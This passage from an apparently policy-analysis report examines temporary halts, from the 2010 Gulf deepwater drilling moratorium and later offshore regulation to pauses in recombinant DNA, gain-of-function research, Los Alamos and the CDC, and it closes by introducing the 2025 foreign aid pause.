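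The order was weaker on restart conditions. Salazar considered letting companies resume early if they met defined criteria, but rejected this because Interior did not yet know what the criteria should be. Interior instead set the order to end on 30 November, to allow time for new rules, further advice and the sealing of the well, and because the hurricane season ended then. This left companies unsure what they would have to show to resume work.

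The injunction did little to help the companies. Within a week an Interior official told industry representatives that a second halt was coming, and one of them took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. Feldman later held Interior in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. An appeals court reversed that decision in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013). It agreed that the second halt was in substance the same as the first, but found that the injunction had not forbidden a new order. Salazar had lifted the second halt before a court could rule in this lawsuit on whether it was legal.

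### The rules written during the halt

Interior issued its first new requirements 11 days after ordering the halt and added more until shortly after it ended.

| Date in 2010 | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Chief executives certify that their companies follow the rules, and outside experts check blowout preventers |
| 18 June | Companies give more detail on the worst spill a well could cause and how a blowout might unfold |
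| 16 August | Interior's staff prepare an environmental assessment of every deepwater drilling plan |
| 30 September (announced) | Companies adopt safety and environmental management systems within a year |
| 14 October | Wells meet stricter standards for casing, cement, pressure tests and blowout preventers |
| 8 November | Companies show that they can quickly get equipment to contain a blowout |

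Some of these requirements filled obvious gaps. Before the accident, Interior had no specific requirements for a negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check that oil and gas cannot get in. An Interior official told GAO that the Deepwater Horizon's crew had probably misread such a test. Interior also began checking diagrams of each blowout preventer. At Macondo, workers trying to regain control of the well had repeatedly activated the wrong part of the device because of a misconnected hydraulic hose.

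Interior wrote these rules so fast because it used emergency procedures and did not wait for the accident investigations to finish. It could have written them while the rigs kept drilling, but the halt stopped companies from starting new deepwater wells under the old rules in the meantime and gave them a strong reason to accept the new ones.

The rules have lasted, with changes. Interior completed a larger rule on well control in 2016, loosened it in 2019 and tightened parts of it again in 2023. In August 2026 it proposed easing its rules for exploratory drilling in Alaska's Arctic waters. *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) describes the proposed changes as targeted.

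### Did Interior withhold permits after the halt?

Salazar ended the halt on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. BP had sealed the Macondo well in September, which freed much of the cleanup equipment, and the Department of the Interior had announced its main safety rules. But the department's decision, *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, set two conditions for each company that wanted to drill. The company's chief executive had to certify that it followed all the rules, and the company needed enforceable commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly after a blowout.

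BOEMRE first approved a well of the kind the halt had covered on 28 February 2011, when it let Noble Energy resume a well the company had begun the previous April. New deepwater drilling had stopped for about nine months, twice as long as the official halt. Oil companies and Gulf politicians accused the government of keeping the moratorium going by withholding permits. The government replied that companies had not yet met the new requirements.

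GAO's data on permits for new wells help to test these claims. The figures below count only permits that companies applied for and received in the same period. The transition ran from 8 June 2010 for shallow water, and from 12 October 2010 for deepwater, to May 2011. The monthly rates are calculated from GAO's totals.

| | January 2005 to 19 April 2010 | Transition to new rules | June to September 2011 |
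|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater permits per month | 6.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Median review, in days | 20 | 68 | 32 |
| Average times returned to the company | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Shallow-water permits per month | 17.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Median review, in days | 11 | 28 | 13.5 |
| Average times returned to the company | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The shallow-water figures support the government's reply. The halt didn't cover shallow-water wells, yet reviews took more than twice as long and approvals fell by about four-fifths. The new rules evidently slowed drilling wherever they applied, although shallow-water oil production had been declining since 1996. Interior's engineers also found errors in the blowout preventer diagrams in companies' applications, and some companies took up to six months to correct them.

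Interior caused part of the delay, as its critics said. When it lifted the halt, it was still working out how companies should prove that they had containment equipment. It issued instructions on 8 November and further guidance on 13 December, so for the first few weeks no company could be sure how to comply. Its engineers also had to learn to read the diagrams they now had to check. On 17 February 2011 Judge Feldman ordered Interior to decide on five delayed applications within 30 days.

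Noble received its permit 11 days later, but this does not prove that the ruling made Interior issue it. A group of major oil companies announced its first containment system on the day of the ruling, and Noble had arranged to use a rival system. The lack of such equipment probably explains most of the delay after December. GAO's data cannot show whether Interior was deliberately holding up applications, as critics claimed, because they leave out those still pending.

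Interior had leverage after the halt because companies need a permit for each new well, so it could enforce its rules one well at a time. A production cap later gave the FAA similar leverage. But Interior would have served companies better by publishing the containment requirement in July, when Salazar was already asking the industry to develop the equipment.

### Lost jobs and oil

Before the halt ended, forecasts of job losses varied widely. In July 2010, an internal Interior Department estimate was about 23,000. In September, a group of federal agencies estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, a lower figure partly because many companies had kept their workers.

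Even the lower forecast of job losses is hard to detect in later employment data. The economist Joseph Aldy compared Gulf Coast counties with others in the region and found that employment and wages rose in the parts of Louisiana most dependent on offshore oil. The halt may still have eliminated jobs, because BP was spending billions of dollars on cleanup and compensation at the time, and Aldy's comparison captures the combined effect of the spill, the spending and the halt. Workers on an idle rig could have lost wages while their neighbours earned more from the cleanup.

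Oil production fell later because the halt did not affect existing wells. Deepwater production in the Gulf reached a record in 2010. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expected the halt to reduce production by about 80,000 barrels a day in 2011. Total production from federal waters in the Gulf fell by about 230,000 barrels a day that year, or 15%. The halt lasted longer in practice than the forecast assumed, which probably explains part of the difference. But the total also includes the yearly decline in output from older wells. Annual production passed its 2010 level in 2016.

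### What auditors found at the new bureau

In February 2011, before the split was complete, GAO put Interior's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk government programs. It doubted that Interior could reorganise and keep up its oversight at the same time. GAO's testimony to Congress that June, *Oil and Gas*, also identified staffing as a problem and warned that the reorganisation would need time and resources.

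These concerns were justified. GAO reported in 2012 that Interior was struggling to hire, train and keep staff, and had no current workforce plan. For about half of the violations inspectors had recorded since 2000, the database did not show when the company had corrected the fault, so Interior could not tell whether dangerous conditions had continued.

BSEE then began a restructuring of its own. In February 2016 GAO reviewed the results and recommended that the bureau update its policies for investigating accidents. Almost six years after the explosion, BSEE was still using the procedures it had inherited from the MMS. Investigators had found in 2010 that these procedures did not require staff to plan an investigation or document evidence, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016). GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* also found limited progress on enforcement and warned that the restructuring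 could weaken environmental compliance. A year later GAO added the restructuring to its high-risk list.

Inspections had improved little. In 2012 BSEE started designing a system to identify the most dangerous production platforms for closer inspection. It tested the system in 2016 but stopped the trial because the method for ranking platforms was not useful enough and the instructions were unclear. GAO reported in 2017 that headquarters had not properly consulted regional staff who had tried similar inspections before and could have spotted the problems earlier.

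BSEE's training program was also understaffed. In July 2016 it had six full-time employees, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps*. The training program at the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, had 59.

A more encouraging outside review supported keeping BSEE independent and found that the bureau had already dealt with four of GAO's recommendations, Petroleum News reported. But the bureau used its predecessor's investigation procedures for more than four years. It had not been rebuilt in any useful sense during that time, and extending the halt by a few months would not have changed that.

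### Back to one offshore agency

The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would recombine the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, and Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The new Marine Minerals Administration handles leasing, permits, inspections and enforcement. The revenue office remains separate, so the merger reverses only part of the 2010 reform.

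The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and made coordination harder. It also says that the Deepwater Horizon disaster resulted mainly from company failures, not from how Interior had organised the MMS, and that the safety rules written since then remain in force. The bureaus carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025.

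Opponents of the merger point to the investigations that followed the spill. The investigations called for "fundamental" reforms, including separate oversight, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could harm safety.

Interior is right that companies made the mistakes on the rig, but a regulator exists to catch such mistakes, and the MMS had no specific rule for the test that the crew probably misread. GAO's findings weaken the case for separation, since BSEE's independence did not give it good investigators or a working inspection plan. But they are a better argument for more staff and training than for a merger, and Interior has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20% while adding seabed minerals to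 their work, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office.

The separate safety bureau lasted almost 15 years, but Interior had created it by a secretary's order and could remove it the same way. The new agency's director has until April 2027 to settle its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspections. *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in August that the first acting director, Matt Giacona, was leaving after less than two months to join Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well.

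## What happened when laboratories stopped dangerous work?

In July 1974, 11 American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. They had no power to enforce the request. The local committees that came out of this pause are still at work, while Interior's separate safety bureau lasted less than 15 years. Later laboratory halts had governments or managers behind them, but few left anything as durable as these committees.

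### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the work. After other researchers found easier ways to join DNA, the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. The committee's letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974.

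In the letter, the committee asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. It urged only caution in putting other animal DNA into bacteria. The rest of molecular biology carried on. To make use of the pause, the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it called for an international meeting.

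Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Compliance was easier than it would be in a larger field, because few laboratories could do the work and most relied on public grants. Anyone who ignored the request would also have revealed it by publishing. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed a leading method of joining DNA, signed the letter and so restricted their own research. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to stop as well.

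In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few were too dangerous to do at all. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH's advisory committee, set up in October 1974, turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976.

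The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, so an institution that ignored them could lose its grants. NIH has used this power ever since and has never had to stop the research again to keep it. Each institution needed its own biosafety committee to review experiments. NIH relaxed the containment rules several times from 1978, as researchers learned that most of the work was less dangerous than they had feared, but it still required the committees.

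The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, had a second pause. In July 1976 its council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier permitted experiments, then extended it to seven months while a panel of residents studied the question. The halt ended with a city ordinance that applied to everyone, including companies the NIH rules didn't cover, and created a local biosafety committee that still exists.

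In 2019, NIH changed its own advisory committee into a broader panel on new technologies and stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials. The institutional committees remain, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to strengthen them and give them more to do. It would also replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural disease agents. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) also shows less paperwork. Institutions would no longer send NIH a list of committee members each year, but would have to keep one on their websites and get NIH approval of their procedures every four years.

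Critics of Asilomar point out that the scientists chose which questions to discuss. They focused on accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. NIH also pays for the research it oversees, much as the Minerals Management Service collected money from the companies it inspected. For laboratory accidents, though, the pause led to an oversight structure that has lasted 50 years, and scientists kept control of their research.

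### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily from person to person. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the teams to leave details out of their papers so that nobody could replicate the work to make a weapon.

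On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in dangerous experiments on the virus. They wanted time to explain the benefits and let governments discuss the risks. The advisory board reviewed two revised papers in March and withdrew its objection to publishing them. Both came out by the end of June. The pause continued past the 60 days because governments had not settled what conditions the laboratories must meet.

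The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after just over a year, but only for countries that had set their conditions for the work. The United States had not, so its scientists had to wait. On 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government released two documents on research with dangerous pathogens, including H5N1. The planned 60 days had been a guess at how long a political decision would take, and the scientists could not make governments keep to it.

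In response to the controversy, the US government told its agencies in March 2012 to review their own projects on 15 pathogens and toxins, and in 2014 it gave universities similar duties. These policies covered "dual-use" research, which could help someone cause harm as well as prevent it. They didn't settle whether the government should pay scientists to make a flu virus spread more easily.

### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–2017

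The next halt began on 17 October 2014, when the U.S. government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) links the halt to earlier safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories.

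The pause affected 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH later exempted ten of them, including attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed for testing treatments. The original scope was evidently too broad, because it included work that officials considered urgent.

The government used the halt to commission a long risk-benefit analysis and consult the biosecurity advisory board, which reported in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then wrote a review framework. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the halt on 19 December, after 38 months.

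Under the framework, a funding agency had to identify proposals that might create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" and refer them to an HHS committee, which advised the agency whether to fund them. Researchers whose projects were still on hold could apply again. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Kawaoka said his team would propose experiments it could not do during the pause. HHS approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but the public learned of the approvals from a news report the next year.

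By January 2023 the committee had reviewed only three proposals, all from NIH, and its recommendations did not bind the agencies, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. With three reviews in five years, a framework that took three years to design barely operated as an oversight structure. Perhaps few scientists proposed such experiments, or they redesigned them to avoid the review. But the funding agencies decided which proposals to refer, so they could equally have been missing risky work.

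HHS was still releasing little about its reviews in 2026. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits or how many projects involved these pathogens, and that it shared some of this information only within the government. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a small number of referrals reflected low risk or poor screening.

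### From the 2024 rules to the 2026 ban

In May 2024, the White House announced rules that covered more experiments than the 2017 framework but fewer than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

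Those rules were to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a revised or new policy within 120 days. NIH then withdrew its notice on how to apply the 2024 rules, so the pause began by discarding the new oversight. Research institutions had already prepared plans and procedures to comply with the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

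In June 2025 NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest. The May 2025 executive order had set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, which passed on 2 September. That month Reason (2025) reported that there was still no new policy and that NIH appeared to be continuing to fund some risky work on viruses. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

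The United States Government's (2026) policy prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. It bans some risky experiments for which earlier rules required extra review.

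Work that only might produce one of these outcomes can still receive money after several checks:

1. The researcher decides whether the project could fall under the policy and confirms that decision in writing.
2. A review group at the researcher's institution, with at least five members, helps to assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them.
3. A single national body reviews the assessment and plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency.
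4. If the agency pays for the project, the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.
5. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

This design addresses a weakness of the 2017 framework by requiring funding agencies to send the national body researchers' statements that a project is safe, not only those that flag a risk. The body can check up to a quarter of the statements of safety each year. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. But the national body still only advises, so an agency could in principle reject its recommendations.

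The policy does not prohibit designing a pathogen purely on a computer, except with partners the government considers a security concern. Instead, it asks a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. It also can't stop privately funded experiments at companies that take no federal money. The government says stopping those would require a new law.

The United States Government made having the new system in place a condition for ending the 2025 suspension, so agencies must first issue their guidance and set up the review body. This condition is better than a fixed date, but researchers can do nothing to meet it. The deadline for creating the review body was 18 October 2026, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review groups. In September the 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according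 to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

Some critics of risky research are also uneasy about the new policy. Lipsitch said it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive," as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The uncertainty comes from the second half of the definition. A tuberculosis experiment may well produce drug-resistant bacteria, one of the seven listed outcomes, but reviewers must then judge whether a slow-spreading, treatable disease could cause serious harm to society. Researchers won't know how reviewers will make that judgment until the review body has decided some cases.

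### Los Alamos in 2004: restarting by risk level

A single laboratory can restart its work piece by piece, without waiting for a national policy. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons, stopped almost all its work in July 2004. The University of California ran the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy.

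On 7 July, Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. On 14 July, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to hide what had happened. Two days after the accident, the director, Peter Nanos, declared a stand-down across the laboratory. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives the fullest account of what followed.

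Managers also cited a worsening safety record. The laboratory had 98 reportable incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. If incidents were independent, a rise of that size would not be unusual even if the underlying danger had not changed. The missing disks, whose supposed theft had alarmed officials, turned out never to have existed. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, two employees had signed an inventory sheet without doing the inventory, and the laboratory fired them. The false inventory was good evidence that a basic security check was not working.

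Managers and NNSA officials divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. The higher the level, the more people had to approve the restart.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Approval needed | Progress of restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | Office work, unclassified computing | An associate director | 75% by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| 2 | 25 | Light laboratory and industrial work | Laboratory director and NNSA site manager | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December |
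| 3 | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | As level 2, after a further independent review | 47% by 16 December, 78% by 3 February 2005, all by 27 May |

Before level 1 work could resume, supervisors met with each employee individually and confirmed that the employee had completed the required reading and training. For the other levels, staff assessed their own work and a board of senior laboratory managers and NNSA officials checked the results. Work with classified disks also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

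This system focused scrutiny on the 43 most hazardous activities while letting most people return to their desks within five weeks. Activities essential to the mission, or to keeping the laboratory safe, could continue under special NNSA oversight through an exception called risk level 0. For example, the laboratory could still ship test fuel to France, avoiding a delay that officials said would have lasted several years and added $1 billion to a project. Some explosive tests never stopped, but they were not allowed to run without the special oversight until May 2005.

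Reviewers found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and 3,047, almost nine in ten of the total, that could wait until afterward, when managers would again be under pressure to meet deadlines. Staff were still working on many of these when the stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, after just over ten months. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) called it a seven-month suspension, which is fair for most of the laboratory but not for its most hazardous work.

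Stopping such a plant also creates hazards. In September 2004 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2004), an independent federal watchdog, told NNSA and the laboratory to monitor plant conditions closely and keep them safe and stable throughout the stand-down.

#### Why nobody knows what it cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down had cost $121 million, and NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that nobody could calculate the real one. The laboratory had not given employees separate codes for time spent on the stand-down, so its accounts did not distinguish that time from normal work.

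NNSA counted a unit's whole labour cost until its last activity had resumed. The laboratory instead estimated how much of each unit's work was at each risk level and counted only the cost of the share that was still stopped. For example, a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day might spend 40% of its time on level 1 work, 50% on level 2 and 10% on level 3, and the three levels might resume after 30, 120 and 200 days.

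1. For the first 30 days everything is stopped, and both methods count $300,000.
2. For the next 90 days, the laboratory counts $6,000 a day, or $540,000, and NNSA counts $900,000.
3. For the last 80 days, the laboratory counts $1,000 a day, or $80,000, and NNSA counts $800,000.
4. The totals are $920,000 and $2 million for the same stand-down.

The laboratory and NNSA also treated support costs differently. The laboratory counted support staff, such as administrators, only while their own work was stopped, whereas NNSA added a share of support costs for all the stopped research.

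| Cost, in millions of dollars | Laboratory | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 74 | 196 |
| Support | 23 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

If the laboratory had counted all support costs, its own method would have given about $155 million. But the NNSA figure is too high, because it includes work that people were actually doing. Neither total includes the cost of fixing the 3,047 problems left for later. The government accepted most of the bill as reasonable but challenged $14.3 million, including $8 million of staff costs for the first two days. An organisation planning a pause could avoid much of this dispute by creating the accounting codes before it stops work.

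#### What the stand-down changed

Managers said almost all the main programs had caught up by the end of September 2005. They caught up partly by spending less time analysing tests and dropping some less important tests, which increased the risk of missing later deadlines. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not make 300 components because Los Alamos could not supply parts. In a project to take apart plutonium weapon cores, the start of a demonstration was delayed by up to 18 months, at an estimated cost of $14 million.

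During the stand-down, Los Alamos scientists moved some work to Sandia and other sites, where they ran tests under those sites' safety approvals. This may have been safer, since the problem was how Los Alamos followed its rules, but it also meant the stand-down stopped less of the program than its official scope suggests.

The most concrete security improvement was in how the laboratory handled classified disks and drives. During the stand-down it destroyed about 15,000 of them and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries run by security specialists. The laboratory had already cut the number from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 after earlier losses, so most of the reduction came before the stand-down.

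Safety habits changed less. In March 2005, while the stand-down was still under way, several employees removed protective equipment in a contaminated area and were exposed to airborne radioactive material. In June, two other employees inhaled acid fumes, and one waited seven weeks to report it despite being hospitalized. In 2006, a contract employee took classified information out of the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

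In June 2006, the contract passed from the University of California alone to a consortium that included the university. GAO reported that the Department of Energy had decided in 2003, before the stand-down, to open the contract to competition, so the change can't simply be credited to the stand-down.

NNSA kept control of the program throughout. It shared the restart decisions, continued to pay the staff and reordered the schedule around its most important weapons. Its site manager had earlier discussed stopping individual facilities one at a time, but the laboratory and NNSA had not agreed on a plan when the two July incidents happened. Stopping one facility at a time would have cost less and let inspectors concentrate on the worst areas, but it would not have reached office staff who handled classified disks.

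### The plutonium facility in 2013

The laboratory's plutonium facility had already stopped some operations before the general stand-down, after two workers were contaminated in August 2003. It had not finished correcting the causes by July 2004, and nine years later it needed another halt.

The main concern this time was criticality, a nuclear chain reaction that can start if too much plutonium comes too close together. It can release a lethal burst of radiation without a nuclear explosion. In 2011 technicians had broken the spacing rules by placing eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. Most of the laboratory's criticality safety engineers then left, many of them unhappy with how managers treated safety, and the remaining staff could not keep up with reviewing procedures.

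On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused the main operations in the facility. Staff rewrote procedures and resumed work in stages, starting with lower-risk tasks. Some of the most hazardous operations did not resume for more than three years. A shortage of specialists had helped cause the pause, and it also prolonged it, because the same few engineers had to approve the restart.

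The long halt did not rebuild the safety staff. The Department of Energy's review of criticality safety for 2016 found that Los Alamos was the only site assessed that did not meet expectations, and the laboratory was still short of qualified engineers. Training someone for this work takes years, and a laboratory with a reputation for ignoring its safety engineers will have trouble hiring more. Managers would have needed to start recruiting in 2011, when the engineers began to leave.

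### The CDC's halt on transfers in 2014

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, chose a narrower halt. In June 2014 it discovered that one of its laboratories might have sent live anthrax to laboratories not equipped to handle it, and dozens of workers took antibiotics as a precaution. The next month it disclosed that its flu laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another agency.

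On 11 July the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, stopped all transfers of biological material out of the agency's high-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, and closed the two laboratories responsible. The others could keep working but could not send out samples until an internal group had checked their procedures for making the material safe. The first laboratory won approval within weeks, while others waited months.

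Limiting the halt to sample transfers made sense, since both accidents had happened when staff sent samples elsewhere. It also let the CDC's scientists keep working during an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. But in December 2014, after the Ebola laboratory had regained permission to transfer samples, staff sent the wrong samples, which may have contained live virus, to a less secure laboratory next door. Nobody became ill, but the new procedures had not prevented the kind of mistake that led to the halt.

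The CDC first put a senior scientist in charge of laboratory safety, then in 2015 created a permanent safety office whose head reported to the director. Outside experts who reviewed the agency that same winter found its safety training inadequate and heard that some employees feared the consequences of reporting accidents. The office is a better result than most of the military stand-downs produced, because it gave someone lasting responsibility for safety across the agency. The CDC could have created it without stopping transfers, but the halt showed which laboratories could not yet prove that their methods worked.

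### Planned length, actual length and expert committees

The table compares what those ordering each halt said about its length with how long it lasted.

| Halt | Planned end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | After experts had assessed the risks | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the NIH guidelines |
| Cambridge, July 1976 | 3 months | 7 months |
| H5N1, January 2012 | 60 days | 12 months, longer in the US |
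| Gain-of-function funding, October 2014 | After a new policy | 38 months |
| Gain-of-function research, May 2025 | New policy due in 120 days | Policy after 441 days, 40 projects still suspended in September 2026 |
| Los Alamos, July 2004 | As each activity passed review | 2 weeks to 10 months |
| Los Alamos plutonium facility, June 2013 | As each operation passed review | More than 3 years for some work |
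| CDC transfers, July 2014 | As each laboratory passed review | Weeks to months |

All three halts that had a set length lasted two to six times as long as planned. Nobody had based the 60-day or 120-day deadlines on an estimate of the work involved, and the governments that had to write the rules faced no consequences for missing the deadlines.

Having an expert committee already in place did not reliably speed up the restart. The biosecurity advisory board was about seven years old when the H5N1 pause began, and it gave its final advice on the papers within three months. The pause lasted another ten months because the board could not set the conditions for laboratories. The same board advised on the gain-of-function pause, which lasted more than three times as long as the H5N1 pause. Scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had no committee for it, and they agreed on provisional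 rules in seven months.

It mattered more whether somebody had the authority to let some work restart before the rest. The Los Alamos review board was new in 2004, but its members could recommend restarting one activity while others stayed closed, and the laboratory already had written procedures for restarting facilities. Government officials who halted gain-of-function research could exempt individual projects, and did so in 2014, but the rest had to wait for a policy covering the whole field. The comparison is rough, because approving a laboratory's paperwork is much easier than deciding whether society should accept the risk of a pandemic.

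### What scientists lost, and the case for longer halts

Scientists who object to these halts say they harm people and projects that pose little danger. A laboratory that depends on grants cannot keep staff for long when the money stops, and a doctoral student who loses a year may have to abandon the project. At Los Alamos, the university kept receiving funding and paying its employees, but visiting researchers had to fly home from the magnet laboratory there, and users lost at least 135 days of magnet time.

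The 2025 suspensions drew the strongest complaints. Forty organisations, led by the microbiology society ASM, wrote in a letter that NIH had stopped standard tuberculosis experiments that scientists had performed safely for more than 40 years, halting work on drugs and diagnostics. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, said all the suspended awards had passed peer review and complied with existing biosafety rules. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

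Supporters of longer halts reply that an accident could harm far more people than the research helps. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that one laboratory working for a year on a deadly, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied the lower chance by 20 million deaths and the higher by 1.4 billion to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. If that is even roughly right, the risk outweighs the loss of several years of research.

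Fouchier argued that these figures ignored the precautions in laboratories like his, and calculated that such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ so much because pandemics from this research are too rare to count, so each side has to multiply several uncertain probabilities. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe, since it leaves almost no room for the kind of human error that sent H5N1 out of the CDC's flu laboratory. The higher estimates have a weakness too, because they apply accident rates from ordinary high-containment laboratories to a few that have extra safeguards.

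NIH director Jay Bhattacharya also disputes the benefits, saying this research "does not protect us from pandemics," as quoted by Reason. But Kawaoka and other virologists say it identifies mutations to watch for in wild viruses and helps with choosing vaccines.

The case for a long halt is convincing for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, but much weaker for routine work on tuberculosis. Lipsitch takes a similar view. He cautiously supported tighter rules when the 2025 order came out, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Other experts warned that the order's vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. Officials could have addressed much of the scientists' objection by naming the experiments they feared most, as Berg's committee did in 1974, and by continuing to pay staff and students on suspended projects until reviewers reached a decision.

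## When does a temporary halt end the program?

Los Alamos recovered from its 2004 stand-down, and US health officials resumed use of a COVID-19 vaccine 11 days after pausing it in April 2021. Two other institutions did not recover from halts they had called temporary. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) stopped most of its work for a 90-day review in January 2025 and closed within six months. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, took its cars off the road in October 2023 and lost its funding 14 months later.

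### The 90-day pause in foreign aid

President Trump ordered the aid pause on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid* (2025), required agencies to stop new commitments and payments of development aid while they reviewed every program for efficiency and consistency with foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide whether to continue, modify or end each program. The Secretary of State could exempt a program or restart it early, but the order set no standard for qualifying. Its opening paragraph described the aid "industry and bureaucracy" as out of line with American interests, although the review was partly meant to determine whether that was true.

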